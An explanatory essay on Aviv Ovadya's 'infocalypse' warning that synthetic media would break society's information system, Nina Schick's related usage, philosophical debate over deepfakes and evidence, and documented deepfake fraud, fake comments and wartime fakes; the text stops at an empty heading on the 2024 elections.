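# The "infocalypse": Aviv Ovadya's warning that synthetic media would break the information system

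## What did Ovadya and Schick warn of?

The "infocalypse", or information apocalypse, is Aviv Ovadya's word for a catastrophic failure in how a society works out what is true. Ovadya, an MIT graduate, had worked as an engineer at companies such as the question-and-answer site Quora, but gave up that work in 2016 to warn people about online misinformation. By early 2018 he was chief technologist at the University of Michigan's Center for Social Media Responsibility, and that February a BuzzFeed News profile brought his warning to a general audience. Two years later the political adviser Nina Schick used the word in a book about deepfakes, with a somewhat different meaning.

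The best-known form of the warning is about synthetic media, meaning images, audio, video or text that AI generates or alters, whether or not anyone means to deceive with them. A deepfake is a realistic piece of synthetic audio, image or video that shows a person doing or saying something they did not. The name combines "deep learning", a way of training neural networks with many layers, with "fake". In *Deepfakes, Intellectual Cynics, and the Cultivation of Digital Sensibility*, the philosopher Taylor Matthews explains that many early deepfakes were made with two competing algorithms. A generator produces new samples from a stock of real images or recordings, and a discriminator tries to pick out the fakes. The generator improves through trial and error until its output passes for genuine footage.

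Writers disagree about what "deepfake" covers. Matthews uses the word only for video. The election study *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021) includes text, and the German edition of Schick's book includes all media made or manipulated by AI, though Schick adds that the field has no consensus yet. They all distinguish deepfakes from "cheapfakes" or "shallowfakes", which need only ordinary editing. Matthews's example is a recording of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, that was slowed down so that she seemed to slur her words, and many viewers thought she was drunk.

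### The talk of 2016

People often confuse two of Ovadya's warnings. The first had little to do with AI. A few weeks before the November 2016 US presidential election, he presented "Infocalypse" to technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to *He Predicted the 2016 Fake News Crisis*, Charlie Warzel's 2018 BuzzFeed News profile, Ovadya argued that Facebook, Twitter and Google had incentives to prioritize clicks, shares, advertising and money over the quality of information, so they rewarded material that was misleading, polarizing, or often both. He feared that this was building towards a critical threshold of toxic misinformation, and he saw no checks that would stop somebody from exploiting it. Employees of the big platforms mostly ignored the talk, including a few from Facebook who later led the company's effort to clean up its News Feed.

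By early 2018 fabrication had become the central concern. Hobbyists were using open-source software to put celebrities' faces on the bodies of pornographic actors. A Stanford team could manipulate recorded video with real-time face tracking, and a University of Washington team could turn an audio clip into lip-synced video of the speaker. Adobe had piloted Voco, a sort of Photoshop for sound. In *What's Worse Than Fake News?*, an essay from that spring, Ovadya (2018) treats fabrication as a second danger. He wrote that Facebook and its peers had begun to take misinformation seriously, but "the next threat—the distortion of reality itself—is fast approaching."

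BuzzFeed's headline credits Ovadya with predicting the fake news crisis of 2016. That is too generous, because his warning came a few weeks before the vote, when false stories were already circulating. Ovadya writes that in 2016 he used an off-the-shelf analytics tool and found that a significant proportion of the most popular news on online platforms was inaccurate or misleading. This was a useful measurement of an existing problem, not a forecast. He was also not the first to draw attention to it. Craig Silverman, later BuzzFeed's media editor, had published a report on how news websites spread online rumours through Columbia University's Tow Center in 2015. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *White Noise, Damn Lies, Deep Fakes and What Really Scares Craig Silverman* (2018) credits that report with foretelling the "misinformation tsunami".

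Ovadya claims less for himself than the headline does. He says that in mid-2016 he was "one of the few raising the alarm", and this seems fair. He blamed the platforms' incentives at a time when the people who ran the platforms did not want to hear about it. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, called it "crazy" to think that fake news on his site had played a crucial role in the election. But Warzel uses this record to make the second warning credible, reporting Ovadya's view that the new crisis is just as plausible as the last one. The record is weak support for that, because someone can be early in noticing a problem that already exists and still be wrong about one that has barely begun.

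### The argument of 2018

Neither Ovadya nor Warzel numbers the steps by which synthetic media would bring about an infocalypse. Put in order, they run as follows:

1. AI makes convincing audio, video and text cheap to fabricate, and anyone can do it.
2. Platforms spread whatever engages people, fabrications included.
3. Checking whether an item is genuine remains slow and costly.
4. People believe some of the fakes, or doubt some of what is real.
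5. Worn out by the effort, some people give up trying to tell true from false.
6. Institutions that need informed citizens stop working.

The first step was new because it would make forgery easy for anyone. Ovadya told Warzel that imitating a voice or inventing a plausible conversation used to take a skilled human, but would soon take a button and some open-source software. "That's where it becomes novel — when anyone can do it because it's trivial," he said. He carried the second step over from 2016. In 2018 he still thought that the platforms rewarded clickbait, and he called Facebook a "content accelerator".

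On the third step, he said he knew of no solution to personalized forgeries and that stopping them would take new infrastructure on the scale of the internet. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, a review from September 2026, still lists the gap between cheap generation and expensive authentication as one of two things that amplify the harm, along with the way platforms make content go viral.

The fourth step has two possible outcomes. Ovadya opens his essay by asking which hurts civilization more, "no one believing anything, or everyone believing lies?" Warnings about deepfakes usually focus on people believing lies, but general disbelief doesn't require a fake. Renee DiResta, a computational propaganda researcher whom Warzel also interviewed, pointed to Donald Trump's denial that the voice on the *Access Hollywood* tape was his. Someone who wants to disown a genuine recording only has to mention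 that the technology exists, an advantage now known as the liar's dividend.

Ovadya also warned of "reality apathy", his term for people giving up on telling true from false because it takes too much effort. It differs from gullibility and distrust in that an apathetic reader has stopped trying to find out what is true, and may not hold a single false belief. Ovadya compared it to an email inbox in which every piece of spam looks just like a message from someone you know, and each sender has their own reason for trying to convince you of something. Sorting the messages would take more effort than it was worth, so you would end up ignoring the inbox. He thought the same could happen to news. As evidence, he said this attitude was already common in places where information is poor and people assume it is wrong, and he worried about it reaching a developed democracy.

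Justin Hendrix, who directed the NYC Media Lab, told Warzel that much the same outcome could come faster if "a couple of big hoaxes" convinced the public that nothing is real. The two scenarios call for different evidence, because Ovadya's requires so many fakes that sorting them becomes a chore, while Hendrix's requires only a few very successful ones that are later exposed.

Ovadya argues least for the last step. He told Warzel that once people stop following the news, the "level of informedness required for functional democracy becomes unstable." In the essay he writes that representative government requires accountability, and that accountability requires "discerning knowledge", which technology is now disrupting. This is plausible, but he does not say how many people would have to stop following the news, for how long, or what a failing legislature or court would look like from outside.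 The first three of the six steps are claims about technology and cost, and Warzel could point to working demonstrations for at least the first. The other three are claims about how people and institutions behave, and in 2018 they rested mostly on analogy and imagined cases.

### Four scenarios

The imagined cases have names, and they do not all follow the same path.

In "diplomacy manipulation", someone uses synthetic media to make people believe an event has occurred, in order to influence relations between states. Ovadya's example is a clip of Trump or the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un declaring nuclear or biological war, made by an algorithm trained on hundreds of hours of footage. The clip need not be perfect, he said, "just good enough" to provoke a reckless retaliation. For this to work, a handful of officials have to believe a fake for a short time. It hardly involves the public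 and doesn't require anyone to become apathetic. This example spread most widely. Brunswick Review, which interviewed Ovadya about what companies could do, has a version in which the US president announces a missile strike on North Korea.

"Polity simulation" combines networks of political bots with astroturfing, which means passing off an organized campaign as a spontaneous movement of citizens. Ovadya imagined AI-written pleas jamming the switchboards of Congress, and senators' inboxes filling with letters, supposedly from constituents, that software had assembled from text, audio and social media profiles. Legislators and regulators would no longer be able to tell real people from bots, and the bots would crowd out the real people. He had a crude precedent from the summer of 2017, when more than a million fake accounts flooded the public comment system of the Federal Communications Commission,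 the US telecoms regulator, in support of repealing the net neutrality rules. Researchers concluded that the automated comments had obscured the legitimate ones.

Phishing is fraud that uses messages pretending to be from someone the victim trusts. In "automated laser phishing", AI scans a target's social media and other public data and writes messages that convincingly imitate people the target knows. Ovadya's example was "an email from a friend that you've been anxiously waiting for". Fraudsters have long tailored messages to rich or important victims, but AI makes the tailoring free, so everyone becomes worth attacking. Ovadya tied this scenario more closely to reality apathy than any other, since it leads directly to the overflowing inbox. He and other researchers also thought automated laser phishing was inevitable.

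The last, "human puppets", is the vaguest. Ovadya defined it as "essentially a mature future cross border market for manipulatable humans", which Warzel explains as a black market in social media influence that deals in people instead of the bots sold in earlier ones. Warzel gives no example. Ovadya put it among the long-range possibilities he called "far-fetched" but would not rule out.

### How firmly Ovadya put it, and what he wanted done

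Ovadya's forecast was more careful than the quotations in the headlines suggest. He did tell Warzel, "We are so screwed it's beyond what most of us can imagine," and he defended alarmism as useful. But his forecast, which covered roughly the next two decades, to the late 2030s, included both things he thought inevitable and things he thought far-fetched. He said that he was not "just shouting 'this is going to happen'" but asking people to take the possibility seriously and examine what would follow. *The coming death of facts?* (2018), a notice from his own university, the University of Michigan, quotes him saying that "the goal isn't to stop technology" but to reach an equilibrium that is good for people.

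The warning was also conditional. In the essay, the infocalypse (which the journal printed as "infopocalypse") arrives "if we fail to take immediate action", and technology may carry society past a point of no return "if we don't act quickly enough". This is a reasonable way to warn people, but it is hard to test. If no collapse comes, the danger may never have been so great, or people may have acted in time. The long horizon is also in tension with the essay's description of the threat as "fast approaching". It would have helped if Ovadya had said what to look out for. When Warzel asked which warning signs he was watching, Ovadya answered, "I'm not sure, really," and added that many had already happened.

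He was much more definite about remedies. Ovadya asked for massive investment by industry, government and civil society, and picked out four projects:

- Monitoring the information ecosystem: continuous measurement of how much popular news is inaccurate, with human fact-checkers to set a baseline, in the manner of his own check in 2016.
- Responsible research and design: boards to review the likely social impact of new AI systems and platforms, on the model of the review boards that vet medical studies.
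- Authenticity infrastructure: tools that establish whether a video is real and tell the viewer. Detecting forgeries might do at first, but "very soon" it might be necessary to prove that a camera had captured a video at a particular time and place, and to show that proof in platforms and browsers.
- Information markets that reward reality: changes to how popularity on Facebook turns into prominence, better media literacy, perhaps a fund that pays people who catch forgeries.

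The list shows how the two warnings fit together. Authenticity infrastructure addresses the third step of the 2018 argument, the effort of checking. The last item addresses the second step, and it would have made just as much sense in the 2016 talk, before anyone had heard of deepfakes. Ovadya called the proposals the tip of a "dimly seen iceberg" and expected many false starts. He doubted that labelling a forgery would be enough, because a label has to affect how people form beliefs.

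### Schick's infocalypse

Schick came to the subject through European politics. In 2014 she was working for a think tank in London when Russia annexed Crimea and then denied having invaded eastern Ukraine. She recalls a broadcast argument with a commentator friendly to the Kremlin. Debate was impossible because they could not agree on the most basic facts. Later examples in her introduction include Moscow's denial of any part in shooting down flight MH17, and the "Lisa case", an invented story about refugees raping a 13-year-old girl in Germany. Russian state television reported the story, and it brought demonstrators to the chancellery in Berlin. These falsehoods spread without the need for AI, through broadcasters and social media, to an audience with real fears.

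In *Deepfakes*, Schick (2020) uses "infocalypse" for the damaged information environment she already saw around her. A review of the book, N'DIGO's *Infocalypse Now* (2021), gives her English definition as the "dangerous and untrustworthy information ecosystem within which most humans now live"; the German edition has "increasingly dangerous". The definition appears in the introduction, and Matthews cites page 9 for the "information apocalypse". In Schick's account, deepfakes are the latest threat within this ecosystem rather than its cause, and she expects them to make it much worse. She blames the speed of change. Four centuries passed between the printing press and photography, whereas the internet, smartphones and social media remade the information environment in about three decades.

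In their printed definitions, Ovadya's infocalypse is a future breakdown and Schick's is a present condition. Ovadya uses the verb "avert", which applies only to something that has not happened yet. Schick borrows a line from the well-known warning video in which a synthetic Barack Obama says that we may end up in a "fucked-up dystopia". She replies that we are already in the middle of it.

Schick credits Ovadya with coining the word in 2016 and says he never fixed on one definition. She says he used it for a range of ideas, including the sheer quantity of bad information and the question of whether there is a critical threshold beyond which a society can no longer cope. She also says that he saw the infocalypse as a continuously developing condition rather than a single event, and that she agrees. By her account, then, her use of the word for a present condition follows one of Ovadya's meanings,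 but her definition leaves out the threshold.

Schick's publishers described the infocalypse both as coming and as already here. The British edition is titled *Deep Fakes and the Infocalypse: What You Urgently Need to Know*. Hachette Book Group published the American edition in August 2020 as *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*, the title given in Kirkus Reviews' notice of *Deepfakes*, but its blurb speaks of a crisis "which we now face". An endorsement from Adam Boulton of Sky News, on the British book site Bookends, praises Schick for alerting readers to "a danger from the future that is already here". Matthews reads her as warning about something that deepfakes could bring about, and Schick does make forecasts. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* quotes her prediction, on page 113, that the "corrupt information ecosystem" would play an even greater role in the 2020 election than it had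 in 2016. She thus describes the ecosystem as already corrupt and expects it to do more harm.

Like Schick, BuzzFeed News came to describe the infocalypse as already under way. It had introduced the warning as a prediction, but in May 2020, three months before the American edition of Schick's book appeared, it ran an article headlined *The Information Apocalypse Is Already Here, And Reality Is Losing* (2020).

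Ovadya's and Schick's definitions require different evidence. Under Ovadya's 2018 definition, the marketplace of ideas has to fail catastrophically, so one can look at a given year and conclude that it has not. Schick's definition requires only that most people live in an untrustworthy information ecosystem. If they did in 2020, the infocalypse had arrived by then, and later events can only make it better or worse. Two people using different definitions may therefore disagree about whether the infocalypse has happened while agreeing on all the facts.

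On January 21, 2026, the American public radio programme Marketplace (2026) ran an interview with Ovadya titled "Welcome to the infocalypse". He had been giving his warning for a decade by then. The title places the infocalypse in the present, as Schick had done. But Ovadya and the host, Meghan McCarty Carino, talked about protecting institutions as well as the state of the information ecosystem, which suggests that they thought institutions could still be protected.

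## Does the argument that deepfakes destroy knowledge hold up?

In 2018, the half of Ovadya's argument about people and institutions rested mostly on analogy. Scholars soon tried to find stronger support for it. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Deepfakes*, Matthews and Kidd (2024) cite a count showing that the number of academic articles on deepfakes rose from three to over 250 between 2018 and 2020. Much of the best work focuses less on fakes that fool people than on how fakes affect the status of genuine recordings as evidence.

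### The liar's dividend

In *Deep Fakes* (2018), the American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron argued that as the public learns how convincingly software can fake audio and video, some people will escape blame for things they really did by calling a genuine recording fake. Renee DiResta had already made this point to Warzel, whose profile came out five months before Chesney and Citron's draft of July 2018. Chesney and Citron coined the phrase "liar's dividend" for the tactic and explained why it might work.

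Chesney and Citron's explanation relies on bias as well as technology. *Deep Fakes* cites research showing that people tend to ignore information that contradicts their beliefs and to read ambiguous evidence in their own favour. Knowing that deepfakes exist gives them an excuse to do so. A politician who claims that evidence is fake therefore only has to give supporters a reason to keep believing what they want to believe. Chesney and Citron thought authoritarians would benefit most, because once truth becomes a matter of opinion, power goes to those whose opinions are most prominent.

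The liar's dividend grows with public awareness of deepfakes. Anyone who warns about them, including Ovadya, BuzzFeed and the two law professors, also makes the liar's excuse more plausible.

But a denial can fail. The philosopher Regina Rini's *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) recounts the case of Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's Finance Ministry, who denied sexually harassing a reporter in 2018. The reporter then released an audio recording. Fukuda conceded that the voice perhaps sounded like his, but said he couldn't tell because he only ever hears his own voice through his own body. The public did not believe him, and he soon resigned. He never blamed a deepfake, so the case proves little about that excuse, but it does show that a recording can still be useful evidence after its subject disowns it. Experiments are needed to measure how much liars gain by denying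 real recordings.

### How much a video proves

The liar's dividend depends on recordings having lost some of their force as evidence. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, tries to explain how that happens. The paper opens with a worry from the news media and blogs that society is heading for an "infopocalypse" in which we cannot tell what is real. Fallis defends the narrower claim that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry to viewers.

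He takes his definition of information from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A signal carries the information that an event happened if the signal is more likely to appear when the event happened than when it didn't. The bigger the difference, the more information it carries. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) points out that video used to carry a lot of information partly because it was harder to fake than a sketch or a spoken statement. Deepfakes increase the number of false positives, meaning convincing videos of events that never happened. Genuine videos then carry less information too, because viewers can't tell them from fakes.

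Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a minister took a bribe. If the minister did, a convincing video of it circulates in 50% of cases. If not, one circulates in 1% of cases. Out of 1,000 ministers, there would be 50 videos of the 100 guilty ones and 9 of the 900 innocent ones. Since 50 of the 59 videos show guilty ministers, a viewer who sees one should be about 85% confident that the bribe happened. The table shows how that confidence changes with different numbers.

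| Videos the viewer counts | Videos of real bribes | Videos of invented bribes | Chance the bribe happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any video, with a false rate of 1% | 50 | 9 | 85% |
| Any video, with a false rate of 20% | 50 | 180 | 22% |
| Only videos from outlets that check, with a false rate of 2% | 50 | 18 | 74% |
| The same, but the outlets show only half as many real bribes | 25 | 18 | 58% |

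The fall from 85% to 22% is the harm Fallis describes, and it is severe, but it doesn't destroy knowledge. Even at 22%, the video more than doubles the viewer's initial estimate. It would carry no information only if videos of invented bribes turned up as often as videos of real ones, in 50% of cases each.

The third row matters more for the infocalypse, because the damage depends on the share of false videos among those a viewer counts as evidence, and viewers have some choice about which to count. Counting only checked footage recovers most of the loss. The fourth row shows a drawback, because cautious outlets will also hold back real footage they can't confirm.

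In *Seeing is not believing*, a popular version of his argument, Fallis also writes that people have limited time and energy and so need sources they can trust without much verifying. Video used to be one. If viewers now have to find out who checked a clip before they can learn anything from it, they are doing some of the work that Ovadya thought would wear them out.

Critics accept the mechanism but doubt its importance. Atencia-Linares and Artiga's *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022) compares videos with the signals that animals send one another, and concludes that the threat might be negligible even if deepfakes do raise the number of false positives. Sorell's *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* (2022) argues that whether people believe a fake is complicated and doesn't necessarily depend on its technical quality. This is right, since the slowed-down Pelosi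 video fooled many people without any AI, and a flawless fake may convince nobody if it shows something absurd. The rate of false positives therefore can't be inferred from the quality of the software.

### Video as a backstop

Rini's claim is stronger, because it covers what people tell each other as well as videos. Most of what anyone knows comes from being told it by someone else, which philosophers call testimony. Testimony works because speakers are expected to be sincere and competent, and those who aren't get a reputation for lying or getting things wrong. Rini argues that recordings are an "epistemic backstop" because they help enforce these norms.

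They do this partly by correcting particular lies. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from his own office showed him ordering the CIA to interfere with the investigation. But Rini thinks the possibility of a recording matters more than the recordings themselves. After Trump fired the FBI director James Comey in 2017, the two men disagreed about why, and Trump hinted that he had tapes of their conversations. A month later he admitted that he had none. Many observers took this as support for Comey, who knew about Nixon's tapes and had good reason to assume that someone might be recording him, which gave him a reason to be truthful.

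Deepfakes threaten this through what Rini calls backstop crises. A damaging recording comes out, its subject says it is fake, and experts argue for weeks over a blink or a lip movement. It doesn't matter much who wins, because the public learns either way that no tape is a "smoking gun" anymore. After several such episodes, a speaker can stop worrying about being on camera. Rini warned in 2020 that "within a few years" people might have little reason to trust the testimony of strangers.

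Rini compares photographs with paintings to show what would be lost. In a Berlin gallery she saw Leo von Klenze's 1857 painting of a temple at Agrigento in Sicily, which she had visited, and something about it seemed wrong. A photograph showed that the painter had used a viewing angle that doesn't exist. Rini follows the philosopher Dan Cavedon-Taylor in holding that a photograph gives us something like perception, while trusting a painting means taking the painter's word. She argues that deepfakes would reduce recordings to the level of paintings, and that recordings could then no longer keep testimony honest because they would be testimony themselves.

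Rini knows that people have faked photographs for a long time, and gives four reasons why deepfakes are different:

- Moving pictures with sound grip people more than stills do.
- Machine learning lets a faker respond quickly to a challenge. In 2016 Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter and said that no camera had caught it. Reporters then found two videos from different angles. A faker with deepfake software could supply a second angle too.
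- Fakers can produce videos in bulk, until people give up trying to assess any of them.
- Video already serves as the check on doubtful photographs, and nothing comparable stands behind video.

The third reason is close to Ovadya's reality apathy. Rini calls it "epistemic learned helplessness".

The argument's weak point is its claim about honesty. Rini suspects that people mislead each other much less than they did before recording became widespread, but she offers no measurement. If she is wrong, losing the backstop would do less harm than she fears. A backstop also doesn't have to be infallible to discourage lying. A minister who expects checked footage to leave viewers 74% sure there was a bribe still has a good reason not to lie about it.

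Sources can also check one another. In the example, a second recording that another outlet obtained and checked independently would raise the 74% to about 99%. Getting a second newsroom to vouch for a fake is harder than generating it from a second angle.

### Norms and the history of faking

Joshua Habgood-Coote, a philosopher at the University of Leeds, attacks the whole line of thought in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023). He names Ovadya and Schick among the sources of what he calls the "Epistemic Apocalypse narrative". He objects that words like "infopocalypse" prompt people to ask whether everything is fundamentally broken or basically fine, when they should examine particular practices.

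Habgood-Coote's main argument is that trust in recordings depends on the practices behind them. He compares cameras with thermometers and scales. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, built and maintained it, even without knowing who they are. In the same way, a viewer relies on practices for making, editing and publishing footage. He quotes the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who observed that digital editing caused no catastrophe because, where photographs serve as evidence, "photo-manipulation is unprofessional, and is punished." On this view, recordings were never a form of perception, so deepfakes can't take that status away. Deepfakes break norms that people were already breaking with misleading edits and false captions, which makes trust somewhat less reasonable. Habgood-Coote therefore accepts the kind of harm Fallis describes, but not the kind Rini describes.

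He supports this with historical examples. In the 1860s William Mumler sold "spirit photographs", made by exposing a plate more than once, and convinced much of the public. After his trial in 1869 the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Two years later the Paris portrait photographer Eugène Appert produced a series on the crimes of the Commune, the radical government that had briefly held the city. He photographed actors, replaced their heads with those of real Communards, pasted the figures onto street scenes and retouched the result. The prints, with dates and lists of names, sold widely.

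Newspapers were hardly better. Until the 1880s, most photographs they printed were hand-made copies, many of them embellished, and printers kept altering pictures even after they could reproduce photographs directly. In 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody fakes". Film-makers used toy boats to show the naval battles of the Spanish-American War.

By the late 1890s, journalists had turned "fake" from a neutral word for a technique into an insult. News photographers followed, making a public commitment to truth part of the job. With these changes in the profession, photo manipulation became less common after the 1930s, even though nobody had invented a tool to detect it.

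This history shows that deepfakes have precedents, but it is less convincing as reassurance. In the 1930s, about sixty years after Mumler's trial, a historian still took Appert's montages for genuine photographs, albeit of staged scenes. A society can eventually adapt and still go through two bad generations first. Rini anticipates this when she discusses the difficulty of the transition, noting that people had norms for judging testimony before recording existed, but nobody alive grew up with them.

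Habgood-Coote also objects that treating deepfakes as a technical problem leads people to look only for technical remedies, such as detectors, and to ignore why so many people distrust the media and politicians, often with good reason. This criticism only partly applies to Ovadya. He wanted infrastructure for verifying authenticity, but he also wanted platforms to change what they reward, which is a social cause of the problem.

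### Cheap fakes and anonymous uploads

One part of the reply is now dated. In 2023 Habgood-Coote called most deepfakes "superbly janky", citing the clumsy fakes of Volodymyr Zelensky and Vladimir Putin from 2022. He said that a good deepfake took large sets of images, technical knowledge, a lot of computing power and often a skilled impersonator. Cavedon-Taylor (2025), in *Deepfakes and Democracy*, described competent deepfakes as nearly indistinguishable from real recordings, and audio fakes as already indistinguishable, though he still thought that making them took specialist knowledge. By September 2026 the review *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* treated cheap generation as a given.

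The argument from norms still holds, because it bases trust in recordings on what people do with them, not on how hard they are to fake. He proposed removing the financial incentives for deepfake pornography, banning deepfake forums on mainstream sites, and taking down open-source deepfake tools. The last of these achieves less once cheap alternatives are easy to find. He also assumed that violations of the norms would stay well short of catastrophic. That depends on the false rate, which rises as fakes become cheaper to make.

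A norm also works only if the people who break it can be punished. Mumler stood trial under his own name, and a newspaper that printed fakes could lose readers, but much of the video on social media comes from accounts that nobody can trace. *Deep Fakes* raises this as a problem for lawsuits, because the data attached to a file may not identify its maker, a careful uploader can use anonymity software, and many uploaders live outside the jurisdiction of American courts. Professional shame is even less likely than a lawsuit to deter these uploaders.

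Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026), in *Deepest Fakes*, take this objection further. They argue that if fakes became free to make and indistinguishable from genuine footage in every respect, a norm would be extremely hard to enforce, since nobody could identify violations. They doubt detectors for the same reason. But they are optimistic about courts, which have always had to deal with lying witnesses. Courts don't take evidence at face value, and the other side can ask who filmed a video, where it has been since and what else supports it.

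Their answer weakens their own objection to Habgood-Coote. If a court can expose a perfect fake from its context, so can an editor, and the profession can then punish whoever passed it on. Norms can therefore hold among people and organizations with reputations to lose, even if every uploader is anonymous, because the norms govern who vouches for a video rather than who makes it. The third row of the table describes this situation, while the second row describes somebody scrolling through a feed, who can't cross-examine anyone.

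Honest bystanders lose the most if people trust footage only after an established outlet has vouched for it. Rini notes that smartphone video has let marginalized people confront a disbelieving public, as with recordings of American police brutality against Black people. Bystanders used to need no reputation as a source, because the footage was enough. Under that condition, they would again depend on whether the outlet takes them seriously.

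### A catch-22

Rini had built on Cavedon-Taylor's account of photographs, but he rejects her forecast and offers a gloomier view. He observes that deepfakes are already good enough to mislead voters, yet have had no marked effect on elections. He thinks this is because politics contains so much spin and lying that voters discount most of what they see, and few people bother to make fakes for such an audience. If reform made politicians more truthful, voters would become more trusting, and a deepfake could then do real damage. Deepfakes therefore give democracies a reason not to clean up their politics, although other reasons may outweigh it. He calls this view "nihilistic" and presents it as a possibility rather than a prediction.

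Ovadya feared that people would become indifferent to everything they saw, but Cavedon-Taylor argues that this indifference currently protects elections.

The argument works only if trust in politicians spreads to political material in general, including anonymous clips. Cavedon-Taylor admits that this is speculative, and there is reason to doubt it. A voter can come to trust a minister's statements without trusting an anonymous video of the minister, and an honest minister's denial of a fake would be more believable than a habitual liar's. The history of news photography also counts against the argument. Photographers gained the public's trust by condemning faking, and faking became less common as that trust grew.

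### The word and the warning

Ovadya's word "infocalypse" and the argument about deepfakes spread partly by different routes, so citations of Ovadya are a poor guide to how far the idea spread. Habgood-Coote cites Ovadya's essay and Schick's book, mainly to criticize them. Matthews and the study of the 2020 US elections cite Schick. Fallis uses "infopocalypse" in his abstract but attributes the worry to the news media and blogs. Rini's idea of learned helplessness closely resembles Ovadya's reality apathy, but she cites the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci and the philosopher Michael Lynch for it, and doesn't cite Ovadya or Schick at all. Chesney and Citron made a similar claim in their own terms, "truth decay" and "trust decay".

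American lawmakers took up the threat early. Diamantis and colleagues list a 2018 Senate bill that would have criminalized certain harmful deepfakes and a 2019 House bill that would have required watermarks. Both died in committee. The defence authorization act for 2020 passed, and it requires annual assessments of foreign efforts to weaponize deepfakes or use them to interfere in elections. These assessments are a small part of the monitoring Ovadya had asked for, but lawmakers did not depend on him for the warning, since Chesney and Citron had been pressing policymakers to act since 2018.

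*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* reports that the FBI and Europol, the European Union's police agency, have also warned about deepfakes, which Europol called "perhaps the most immediately tangible, damaging application" of AI. This ranks deepfakes high among the harmful uses of AI, but it is a much weaker claim than that a society is about to lose its means of knowing what is true.

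## Which of the predicted harms have occurred?

Of the four harms Ovadya imagined in 2018, personalized fraud has come closest to his description. Software can also write the fake letters and imitate the leaders in his other scenarios, but the damage from those uses is harder to find. Synthetic sexual images of private people and synthetic attack ads that political campaigns openly pay for have become more prominent than his scenarios suggested.

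### Fraud and phishing

In 2024 the security researcher Fredrik Heiding and colleagues used language models to build an automated laser phishing system and tested it on volunteers. Of the people who received its emails, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. For generic phishing emails, the share was 12%. With only 101 participants, the match with the experts is approximate, but the gap between 54% and 12% is too large to dismiss. The result supports Ovadya's main point about cost, since the software matched the experts without using their time.

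Criminals have used deepfakes to defraud rich targets. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent scammers about $25 million after a video call in which the chief financial officer and other colleagues were synthetic. Fraud aimed at ordinary people often looks cruder. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* describes advertisers on Meta's platforms who used deepfakes of Donald Trump, Elon Musk, Bernie Sanders and others to promote fictitious stimulus checks and government spending cards, often to older people. These scammers were among the biggest political advertisers on the platforms. Meta disabled some of the accounts, but only after they had spent substantial sums, in some cases over $1 million.

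These ads show the same fake politician to a mass audience, whereas Ovadya imagined a different fake friend for each victim. The ads are closer to his older complaint about platforms, because Meta was earning money from the deception.

It is difficult to say how much AI has added to losses from impersonation scams. Americans told the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that they lost $2.95 billion to impostors in 2024. That figure covers everyone who pretended to be a relative, a bank or an official, and doesn't separate scams that used cloned voices or machine-written emails from those that didn't. It also leaves out losses that victims never reported.

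Ovadya also expected people to respond to fake messages by ignoring their inboxes. But Heiding's volunteers clicked on half of the well-made fakes they received, so they were still reading their email and were still too trusting.

### Fake constituents

Polity simulation has been technically possible since at least 2019. That year a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of the comments, and the people Weiss tested couldn't tell them from human ones. He then told the agency what he had done.

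Legislators were no better at recognizing machine-written text. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 letters to more than 7,000 state legislators, some written by students and the rest by GPT-3, an early large language model. The response rates for the two groups of letters differed by less than two percentage points.

Both of these were researchers' tests. The best-documented flood of fake comments is still the one Ovadya cited from 2017, which was much bigger than he knew. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the net neutrality rules were fake. The broadband industry paid for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them, and one college student submitted 7.7 million using made-up names, both without modern language models.

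Writing the letters was therefore never the main obstacle, but AI makes fake ones harder to detect. Analysts caught many of the 2017 comments because they shared the same sentences with a few words swapped, and a language model can word every letter differently. To know whether its correspondents exist, an agency will have to check their identities, which also makes it harder for real people to comment.

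### War and diplomacy

Fakes now routinely accompany wars. The crude fake video of Volodymyr Zelensky in March 2022 showed him telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms, and he responded with a real video the same day. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a deepfake showed a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft, and some Indian news outlets repeated it. A month later, during the war between Israel and Iran, BBC Verify found that the three most-viewed AI fakes had over 100 million views combined.

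None of these clips set off the reckless retaliation Ovadya feared. Each appeared during a war that had already begun, and the clips mostly showed the public good or bad news from the front. His scenario depends on how a few officials react, and they can check what they see through intelligence services or by phone.

In the summer of 2025, an impostor used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress through the messaging app Signal. This direct approach to officials is closer to Ovadya's scenario than any viral video. A US official told the Associated Press that the attempts were unsophisticated and had failed.

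In December 2016 an ordinary fake article provoked a nuclear threat. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, read an invented story in which a former Israeli minister threatened to destroy Pakistan, and he reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry answered that the story was false, and the matter ended there. The episode shows that a senior official can fall for a fake, and that there may be time to correct the mistake. A rash retaliation would be a rare event, so the few years without one since 2018 are only weak evidence that the risk is low.

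A case from 2024 resembles Ovadya's market for "human puppets", or manipulatable people. American prosecutors alleged that two employees of the Russian broadcaster RT had secretly put nearly $10 million into a Tennessee company, which paid well-known American commentators for videos. Several said they hadn't known where the money came from. But this was a single covert deal arranged by hand, whereas Ovadya had imagined a mature market.

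### The elections of 2024

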